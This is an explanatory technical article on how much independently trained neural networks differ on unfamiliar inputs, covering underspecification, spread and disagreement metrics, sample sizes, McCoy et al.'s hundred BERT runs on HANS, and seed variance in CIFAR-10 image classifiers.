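# Behavioural variability across independently trained networks on out-of-distribution inputs

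## What is measured: spread across training runs on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a quantity. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, computes a penalty called the loss based on how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Several steps involve chance, so training the same design twice on the same data usually produces two different networks. The two tend to do about equally well on new examples of the familiar kind, but their answers can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. Researchers treat the size of that difference as a clue to how many ways of doing the task the training data left open,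 and to how much a single network can be trusted outside the conditions of its training.

A run is one complete training of a network. The runs in a population share the same architecture (the layout of the network), data and settings, and differ only in their random choices. An in-distribution input is a new input from the same source as the training data, such as another photograph from the same collection. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or range, such as a photograph from another make of camera or a sequence twice as long as any in training.

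### Where the randomness comes from

The program draws a network's initial weights at random because, if all the units in a layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical adjustments and remain copies of one another. It then shuffles the training examples and works through them in small batches, each of which gives a slightly different estimate of how to change the weights to reduce the error. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists further sources of randomness: random crops and flips of the training images, techniques such as dropout that switch off parts of the network at random during training, and low-level graphics-card routines that are faster but not exactly repeatable.

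A seed is a number that fixes the stream of pseudo-random numbers a training run uses. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not by itself guarantee the same result, and on graphics cards exact repeatability is often impractical. Simpler hardware allows it. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small agents on one laptop processor to pick up a ball in a grid world, and re-running a seed reproduced the weights bit for bit.

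The source of randomness seems to have little effect on how much trained networks vary. Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, or a few together, and trained 100 image classifiers for each case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The networks averaged about 90% accuracy, and the standard deviation of that accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points in every case. They then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit precision allows and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the data, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points, though both were at about 90% by the end of training. Over many runs, changes this small produced roughly as much variation as the other sources did.

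Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested when in training this sensitivity occurs. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed one copy, and trained both to the end with the same batches and random numbers. Early in training, a small change to a single weight reliably led to different final networks. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and networks that had already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments the effect faded more slowly, and variation was nearly as high when the randomness began after 50 of 500 passes as when it began at the start. The difference may be partly due to method, since Summers and Dinneen let fresh randomness continue to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. In both cases, the numerical distance between seeds doesn't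 matter, so seeds 7 and 8 give networks no more alike than seeds 7 and 7,000.

### Why the training data leave room for different networks

Sensitivity can produce different networks only if more than one setting of the weights fits the data. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that when a network has more weights (*n*) than data points (*d*), the settings that minimise the loss usually form a surface of *n* − *d* dimensions. A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples would have 950,000 independent directions in which its weights could move without worsening the fit.

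Some of this freedom does not affect a network's outputs. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that one extra unit per layer is enough to join the equivalent minima these swaps produce into a single connected surface. The freedom that matters here is the choice among functions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

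The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues uses a textbook epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the case counts determine only that difference. If the counts show growth of 0.1 per day, a transmission rate of 0.6 with two infectious days fits (0.6 − 0.5), and so does a rate of 0.15 with twenty (0.15 − 0.05). Yet the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. Holding back some of the early counts as a test would not help, because both versions predict them equally well. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting program happened to start.

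An in-distribution test of a neural network has the same weakness as those early case counts, because training has already forced the runs to agree on inputs like the test items, but not on OOD inputs. The same paper describes ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and differ only in the random initial weights of their last training stage. Their scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Two of the ten had nearly identical calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) on each of the four familiar camera types, but markedly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

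Every run can also learn the same mistake from the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they already suspect. This cue improves the score on the training source, so any well-trained run will tend to use it, and all of them will give the same wrong answers on patients without ink. In such a shared failure, spread is low and error is high. Retraining from new seeds shows where the data leave a network's behaviour undetermined, but it does not help with mistakes that every run learns from the data.

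### From runs to a table of answers

A measurement begins with *N* runs that differ only in their seeds. The experimenter trains them to a matched loss, or at least checks that their in-distribution scores agree, because otherwise the spread would include differences between half-trained and finished networks. For example, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) stopped each run shortly after its loss fell below a threshold set for the task.

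The next step is to choose an OOD set, and every later measurement depends on that choice. Longer sequences and blurred photographs test different properties of a network. When D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 image classifiers on several kinds of corrupted picture, a run's success on one kind only weakly predicted its success on another. A figure for a network's spread on OOD inputs is therefore incomplete unless the inputs are specified.

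The experimenter then tests every run on every item and stores the individual answers in a table with one row per run and one column per item. This takes almost no extra work, and the table can be used to measure either how much the runs' overall scores vary or how much their answers to each item vary, whereas a list of final scores would allow only the first.

D'Amour and colleagues add two checks before they attribute a spread to underspecification. They check that the in-distribution score does not predict the out-of-distribution score, because if it does, the runs were not matched. They also check that the variation is larger than scattered errors on a limited number of items would produce alone.

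### Score spread and response disagreement

Score spread is the standard deviation of the runs' summary scores. With $s_i$ for the accuracy or loss of run $i$, and $\bar{s}$ for the average over runs,

$$\text{score spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}.$$

Some researchers divide by $N-1$ instead, which corrects for having estimated the average from the same runs. The correction increases the result by 12% with five runs and by 1% with fifty. Huang and colleagues divide by $N$ and call the result, when computed on OOD losses, "behavioural degeneracy".

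How much a score varies across training runs depends heavily on which score is used. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified local robustness, the extent to which a mathematical proof guarantees that small changes to an input cannot alter the network's answer. This score had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier result in which plain accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a standard deviation of 0.1% across 50 seeds.

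Response disagreement compares answers item by item. For labels it is the probability that two runs, picked at random, answer a random item differently:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(x_m)\neq\hat{y}_j(x_m)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of items, $\hat{y}_i(x_m)$ is the label that run $i$ gives to item $m$, and the bracket counts 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, use the quantity for a single pair of runs under its common name, churn. For numerical outputs $f_i(x)$ the natural counterpart is the variance of the outputs on each input,

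$$V(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_i(x)-\bar{f}(x)\big)^2,$$

averaged over the inputs, with $\bar{f}(x)$ for the mean output of the runs.

Score spread can be zero even when two runs disagree on every item. Suppose two runs each answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Their scores are identical, but they agree on every question if they miss the same half and on none if they miss opposite halves. For two-way labels, the disagreement between two runs equals $e_1+e_2-2e_{12}$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates and $e_{12}$ is the share of items that both get wrong. At fixed error rates, disagreement can therefore fall only if the share of items that both get wrong rises. With more than two labels, runs can also disagree by giving different wrong answers to the same item.

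Networks with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree on many individual images. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers differed in accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point, but pairs of them disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. The gap between accuracy spread and disagreement can widen on OOD inputs. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 image classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The spread in accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points, hardly more than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Yet pairs of runs disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same 113 classes.

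A model that Reveron-Fonseca borrows from educational testing shows where the disagreement goes. It splits the outcome of run $s$ on item $m$, in repetition $r$ of the test, into separate contributions:

$$y_{smr}=\mu+a_s+b_m+(ab)_{sm}+e_{smr}.$$

The term $a_s$ records that some runs are better than others overall, and $b_m$ that some items are harder for everyone. The term $(ab)_{sm}$ records that a particular run finds a particular item easier or harder than the other runs do, and $e_{smr}$ is the noise left when the same network faces the same item again, which arises when a network picks its actions partly at random. Averaged over $M$ items, a run's score varies from seed to seed with variance

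$$\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{M}.$$

Averaging divides each item-level difference by the number of items, so these differences nearly vanish from the score on a test of 10,000 images. Much of the small spread that remains can be noise from the finite test set, as Jordan (2023) found for standard image classifiers in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*.

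Measuring disagreement over labels also misses how narrowly a network chose each label. Banerjee and colleagues trained 100 small networks to distinguish two classes of images and compared the margins behind their answers. They found runs with similar accuracy and similar churn, one of which was noticeably less confident. Labels are enough for most purposes, but a group of networks that give the same labels may include some that are close to switching labels.

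### Error splits into a shared part and a spread

For numerical outputs under squared error, the relation between being consistent and being right is exact. Fix one input with target $y$ and write each run's error as the sum of two steps, from the run to the mean output and from the mean output to the target:

$$f_i-y=(f_i-\bar{f})+(\bar{f}-y).$$

Square both sides and average over the runs. The squares of the two steps remain, together with a cross term $2(\bar{f}-y)$ times the average of $(f_i-\bar{f})$. That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. What is left is

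$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y)^2=(\bar{f}-y)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-\bar{f})^2.$$

The average squared error equals the squared error of the mean output plus the variance across runs. This result goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994, who used it to explain why averaging several networks helps. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to groups of AI forecasters.

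Some small numbers show what it implies. The target is 1.0 throughout, and each row gives the outputs of three runs.

| Outputs of three runs | Average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.387 | 0.360 | 0.027 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.027 |

The runs in the second row are perfectly consistent and still wrong, which makes them a pure case of shared failure. Removing all the variance from the first row lowers its error only from 0.387 to 0.360. The third row has the same spread as the first but about a fourteenth of its error.

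The variance term does not contain the target $y$, so researchers can compute it on inputs for which nobody knows the right answer, which is much of its appeal. For the same reason, it does not measure how far the mean output lies from the truth. Because the squared error of the mean is never negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the variance. A large spread therefore proves that some of the runs are substantially wrong, but a small spread is compatible with any amount of error. The same is true of predicted labels. When two runs disagree on a label, at least one of them is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, but runs that agree fully can have any error rate.

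Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the identity to a family of other losses, including the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training, provided the rule for averaging the outputs changes to suit the loss. The same addition does not work for right-or-wrong scoring, where they show that the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answers are. Suppose three runs answer A, A and B, and the majority decides. If A is correct, the runs are wrong a third of the time on average and the majority is right, so the vote improves on the average run. If B is correct, the runs are wrong two thirds of the time and the majority is wrong, so the vote does worse than the average run, although the disagreement is the same.

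### How many runs it takes

A standard deviation from a handful of runs is a rough estimate. When scores follow a bell curve, the variance estimated from $N$ runs has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$. Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the standard deviation carries a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}.$$

The relative error in the estimated spread is about 35% with five runs, 24% with ten and 10% with fifty. If the true spread is 4 points, estimates from five runs will commonly range from 2.6 to 5.4 points. Comparing two conditions is harder because both estimates are uncertain. The ratio of the two spreads is uncertain by about half with five runs per condition, and by about 14% with fifty. Strong evidence that a change to training reduced the spread by a fifth therefore requires more than fifty runs per condition. The formula also assumes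 that the scores form a single cluster, so it is misleading when some runs score near 0% and the rest near 100%.

Testing whether one method beats another on average takes fewer runs, if the score is good. The usual procedure, described in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, is to run a pilot of perhaps ten seeds, estimate how much the difference between the methods varies from seed to seed, choose the smallest difference worth detecting, and calculate how many seeds are needed. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that, for two kinds of agent, about ten seeds, with both agents trained on each, would detect a gap of 10 percentage points in final success. Detecting the same gap in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task would take about a hundred seeds, and so ten times the computing time, because 76% of the variation in that verdict was noise from the evaluation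 itself.

Many published comparisons use a single run per method. In medical imaging, two seeds of the same method can differ by a statistically significant margin, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how seed variation increases the evidence needed to call one method better than another. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, ask how many runs an average must include before it fairly represents the training procedure.

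### Why the mean belongs beside the spread

Spread and average error often rise together, sometimes because every loss has grown by the same factor. Losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If harder inputs raise every loss tenfold, the standard deviation also rises tenfold, although the ratios between the runs' losses are unchanged. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this effect, but the result is unstable when the mean is close to zero. Accuracies are confined to the range from 0 to 100%, so runs that average 2% have little room to differ, and a set of runs that all fail can look consistent.

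Huang and colleagues found that in three of their four tasks, a change to training that raised the average OOD loss also raised its spread. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate how reliable its answer is. The further the test data lay from the training data, the worse these classifiers did and the more their scores varied between seeds. A reader who sees only the spread can't tell whether the runs handled the new inputs in different ways or all got worse.

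Average accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is only loosely linked to the spread across runs, so neither can replace the other. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers had similarly low average accuracy on heavily pixelated pictures (20%) and on ObjectNet (26%), but the standard deviation across runs was 2.4 percentage points on the pixelated pictures and 0.2 on ObjectNet.

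## A hundred BERT models tested on sentence structure

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs scored almost identically on ordinary test sentences. On sentences where word order decides the answer, some runs were almost always wrong and others were right about half the time. Two experiments in 2018 had found a similar spread in much simpler settings.

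### Earlier results on artificial tasks

*The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian, 2018) tested a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on a rewriting task. There were 40 input symbols, and the network had to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from that symbol's own output alphabet. The training sequences were five to ten symbols long and never repeated a symbol. The rule does not depend on length or repetition, so a network that had learned only the rule would cope with changes in either. Fifty runs averaged 99.85% accuracy on new sequences like those in training, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, they averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 21 points and a range from 0.15% to 97.6%.

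Runs that scored higher on long sequences tended to score lower on sequences with repeated symbols (correlation −0.71), so the runs did not differ simply in whether they had learned the rule. The run with the best score on long sequences had the worst score on repeats, 45.7%, and the run with the best score on repeats, 99.85%, scored only 1.4% on long sequences.

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained recurrent networks on eight lookup tables, each of which converts any three-digit binary string into another. The networks also learned the 64 ways of applying one table after another, with two inputs withheld from each combination as a test. A network that performed the two lookups in turn would get all the withheld items right. Across the 50,000 runs of the main search (McCoy, Min and Linzen later cited 5,000), the average score was 19.6%, and only 0.75%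 of runs scored above 90%. Liška and colleagues then retrained 1,000 times from the initial weights of one of the best runs and 1,000 times from those of one of the worst. Both sets succeeded about equally often, so they concluded that the difference came from the random order of training examples rather than the initial weights.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately left certain kinds of input out of the training set. McCoy, Min and Linzen wanted to know whether runs would vary as much after training on ordinary language without such deliberate omissions.

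### The inference task and the word-overlap heuristic

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Google's researchers pretrained it on a large body of text, mainly by having it predict hidden words. Other researchers can fine-tune it for a particular task by continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples. The task here was natural language inference, in which the network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 such pairs with hypotheses written by crowdworkers.

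When a hypothesis in MNLI uses only words from its premise, the right answer is usually "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. A network can therefore do well on MNLI with the word-overlap heuristic, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The heuristic fails on this pair:

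- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

The same paper introduced a test set called HANS to detect the heuristic. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 items each. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. Ten templates test word overlap in general. The other twenty test two special cases, one where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise and one where it is a complete clause or phrase within the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the items. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well whether the heuristic was right or wrong.

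*Right for the Wrong Reasons* tested a single fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0% on the subject-object swaps, such as the doctor and lawyer pair above. From that result alone, one might conclude that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI cannot use the difference between subject and object.

### The hundred runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels. That classifier has about 2,300 weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT itself, although fine-tuning adjusts both.

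On 9,815 MNLI pairs kept out of training, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

Two runs that agree this often must share most of their mistakes. Each is wrong on about 16% of the items and they disagree on only 6.9%, so both are wrong on at least 12.5%, more than three quarters of a typical run's errors. Some of the 526 items that every run got wrong are probably mislabelled. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as knowing that nodding is different from shaking one's head.

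Scores on familiar inputs can vary more than this between fine-tuning runs. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the same size of BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase task, Jordan found that the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. For a larger version of BERT, the standard deviation was 2.24 points.

On the HANS items where the heuristic gives the right answer, the runs again behaved alike, with average scores of 96% to 99% on the three groups of templates. On the overlap items where it gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Every run got at least 93% of the overlap items right when the correct answer was "entailment", so the best runs were not just guessing.

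The table shows results for the five overlap templates on which the heuristic fails. The last row shows a template on which the heuristic gives the right answer, for comparison.

| Template | Premise | Hypothesis | Range | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0–66% | 19% | 17 |
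| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4–76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9–67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12–72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive, not entailed | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0–4% | 1% | 1 |
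| Passive, entailed | The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | 99–100% | 100% | 0 |

The earlier run's 0% on swaps was therefore the bottom of a range that extends to 66%. The number of test items cannot explain a range this wide. With 1,000 items and an average accuracy of 19%, independent errors would give a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but the observed standard deviation is 17 points.

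The runs are most consistent on the two passive templates, where they answer "entailment" to nearly every item. They are therefore almost always right on the entailed passives and almost always wrong on the non-entailed ones, with nearly the same standard deviation on both. Low spread does not show that the runs are reliable, because no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right. The spread is far larger on the swaps, where the best run got about two thirds right.

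For HANS, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* reports only scores, not how often two runs agreed on the same item, but the scores limit how much the runs can have disagreed. Because there are only two labels, two runs disagree on an item only when exactly one is right, so their disagreement is at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum. On the non-entailed passives, the sum averages about 2%, so two runs agreed on at least about 98% of the items on average. On the swaps, the best and worst runs must have disagreed on 66% of the items. Two runs that both scored 19% could have disagreed on anywhere from 0% to 38% of the items.

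### Why the scores move so much

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, studied the same problem at about the same time, with fewer runs but more models and test sets. They trained each model with ten seeds on MNLI combined with a similar dataset. BERT averaged 62.3% on HANS as a whole, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about six times its standard deviation on MNLI. The HANS deviation is much smaller than the 17 points for swaps because the overall score averages over all 30 templates, and the runs hardly differ on most of them.

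Zhou and colleagues separated the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets item $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Over $N$ items,

$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\text{Var}(C_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i,C_j).$$

The first part of the variance is what would remain if success on one item were unrelated to success on any other. The second part comes from items that runs tend to get right or wrong together. On MNLI the two parts are of similar size, with square roots of 0.18 and 0.16 points. On HANS the square roots are 0.10 and 1.51 points, so the first part makes up less than half a percent of the variance.

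Items from one HANS template share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so a run that gets one of them right tends to get many others right. A larger test set averages out unrelated errors but not a difference that affects a whole template, so for measuring spread between runs, HANS is closer to a test of 30 questions than to one of 30,000.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the spread by choosing when to stop each run. They picked the saved version of each network that scored highest on 80% of HANS, then tested it on the other 20%. Compared with choosing by MNLI score, this raised the mean from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

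### The proposed explanation and remedies

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve. If training is equally likely to reach any of them, the initial weights and the order of the data determine more or less arbitrarily which one a run ends in. Their experiment did not examine the minima directly, but *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) later found that fine-tuned models with different strategies lie in separate regions of the loss surface.

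The results support the idea that there are many minima more strongly than the idea that these minima are equally attractive. The average score of 28% shows that training favours the heuristic, and chance affects how far a run departs from it. The explanation also covers only the differences between runs, not why all 100 failed on the same passives.

As one remedy, they propose a model with a stronger inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some kinds of rule over others. They note that people arrive at similar grammars despite hearing very different speech as children. A stronger preference should make runs more alike, but it makes them more accurate only if it favours the right rule. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an older network called ESIM had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points on HANS, a tenth of BERT's, but it averaged 49.9%, about the same as the 50% a network would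 score by always answering "entailment".

Larger networks and more pretraining data raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the spread. RoBERTa-large, which is larger than BERT and was pretrained on more data, averaged 75.9% on HANS with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. It also beat BERT on a test of numerical reasoning, averaging 61% compared with 39%, but its standard deviation was 5.3 points and BERT's was 3.8.

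The other remedy is to train on more kinds of sentence, so that solutions that ignore word order no longer fit the data. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, using the 100 runs as a baseline. They swapped subjects and objects in MNLI sentences and added up to 1,215 of the resulting pairs to the training set, an increase of less than half a percent. With the largest addition, average accuracy on the overlap items where the heuristic fails rose from 28% to 73%, and MNLI accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy on subject-object swaps reached 100%, so the runs could not differ on them. Accuracy on relative clauses, which were not among the added examples, rose from 33% to 83%.

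Accuracy on the non-entailed passives rose only from 1% to 13%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT already represents subjects and objects well enough to learn from a few examples that they matter, but may not represent passives well enough. Adding examples of passives can also replace one shared failure with another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment in which the added training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones. BERT then scored 0% on the entailed passives, which all 100 later runs, trained without such additions, got almost entirely right.

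### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy, Min and Linzen conjectured that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but HANS scores varied both among runs from the same pretrained model and between pretrained models. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07, so picking the run with the best MNLI score would be little better for HANS than picking one at random.

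In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller BERT 25 times, released all 25 versions, and fine-tuned each one five times on MNLI. They also measured agreement on individual HANS items.

| Items | Agreement, same pretraining | Agreement, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all items | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment items | 88.3% | 81.9% |

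The results support the conjecture. Changing the pretraining seed reduced agreement by 3.5 points on MNLI and by 6.4 points on the HANS items where the heuristic fails. Accuracy on those HANS items varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

An agreement rate of 82% can consist largely of shared errors. In the 100-run experiment, average accuracy over all non-entailment items was about 15%. Two runs with that accuracy would agree on about 74% of the items even if their correct answers were unrelated, mostly because both would wrongly answer "entailment".

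## Image classifiers retrained from different seeds

The BERT runs differed on HANS by far more than the number of test items could explain. Image classifiers tested on ordinary pictures also differ from seed to seed, but most of that variation is noise from the test set. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range from 89.01% to 90.83%. Computer-vision researchers often treat a gap as large as that range as a publishable advance. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others and suspected that many published results are partly due to a lucky seed.

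The gap between the best and worst seeds doesn't by itself show that the best seed produced a better network. In 10,000 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest values usually lie almost eight standard deviations apart, which here is about 1.8 points. Finding out whether the network is better requires testing it on other images.

### Lucky seeds on a second set of pictures

Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. After 64 passes, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and the worst.

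Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and compared each run's scores on them. After four passes, runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, but after 64 passes this correlation had almost disappeared. The quarter of runs with the best scores on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, although their lead on the first half must have been roughly 0.27 points. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Retraining this network many times and keeping the highest scorer would therefore improve accuracy on new images by almost nothing.

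### Separating test-set noise from real differences

Test-set variance is the variance, across runs, of the score on one particular set of *n* test items. Distribution-wise variance is the variance, across runs, of the score each network would get on an unlimited supply of items from the same source. Jordan proves that test-set variance overestimates distribution-wise variance on average, because a finite test set adds sampling noise.

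A small calculation shows how much luck to expect from 10,000 images. Suppose every run has a true error rate of 5.6%, and every image is equally likely to trip it up. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.056\times 0.944}\approx 23\ \text{images},$$

or 0.23 percentage points. Identical networks would therefore differ by a few tenths of a point, more than the 0.15 that Jordan observed.

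The binomial figure is too high because images are not equally hard. Suppose every run gets the same 200 images wrong, has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 720 others wrong, and gets the rest right. The average error is still 560 images, but only the 720 uncertain images vary between runs, so the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{720\times 0.25}\approx 13$ images, or 0.13 points.

With 60,000 runs, Jordan could estimate the error rate $\varepsilon_i$ of each image separately. If a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance of test-set accuracy should be the sum of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ over all images, divided by $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of images. After 64 passes, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another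 correctly. If these errors were independent, both images would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

Whatever variance remains after subtracting this prediction comes from runs that are better or worse across many images at once. Jordan's estimator of the distribution-wise variance is that remainder, slightly rescaled:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{err}_S)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right),$$

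where $\text{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the test set. It is the average covariance between pairs of items, the same part of the variance that dominated Zhou and colleagues' results on HANS. For the four-pass networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the independent-error prediction 0.22, which leaves a real standard deviation of 0.52. For the 64-pass networks only 0.033 remains.

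The estimator requires every run's answer to every item, and a great many runs if the real differences are small. After 64 passes, the observed variance exceeds the prediction by only about 5%. Fifty runs would be too few to detect this excess, because the estimate of the observed variance alone would be uncertain by about 20%.

Jordan also explains why so much noise remains even in fully trained networks. Populations of runs tend to be calibrated class by class, a property that also links the disagreement between runs to their error rate. For example, about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" are cats. Suppose a task has two classes and a fraction $q$ of runs labels an image positive. If calibration holds, the image is positive with probability $q$, so the average error is $2q(1-q)$ and the variance of the error across runs is half that, $q(1-q)$. When the real differences between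 runs are negligible, the variance of the error rate on a test set of $n$ images is therefore about the error rate divided by $2n$. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and it fitted the measured spread almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$).

### Limits of the result on familiar inputs

The real, distribution-wise variance is small only when training is stable. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, the test-set standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance grew fivefold.

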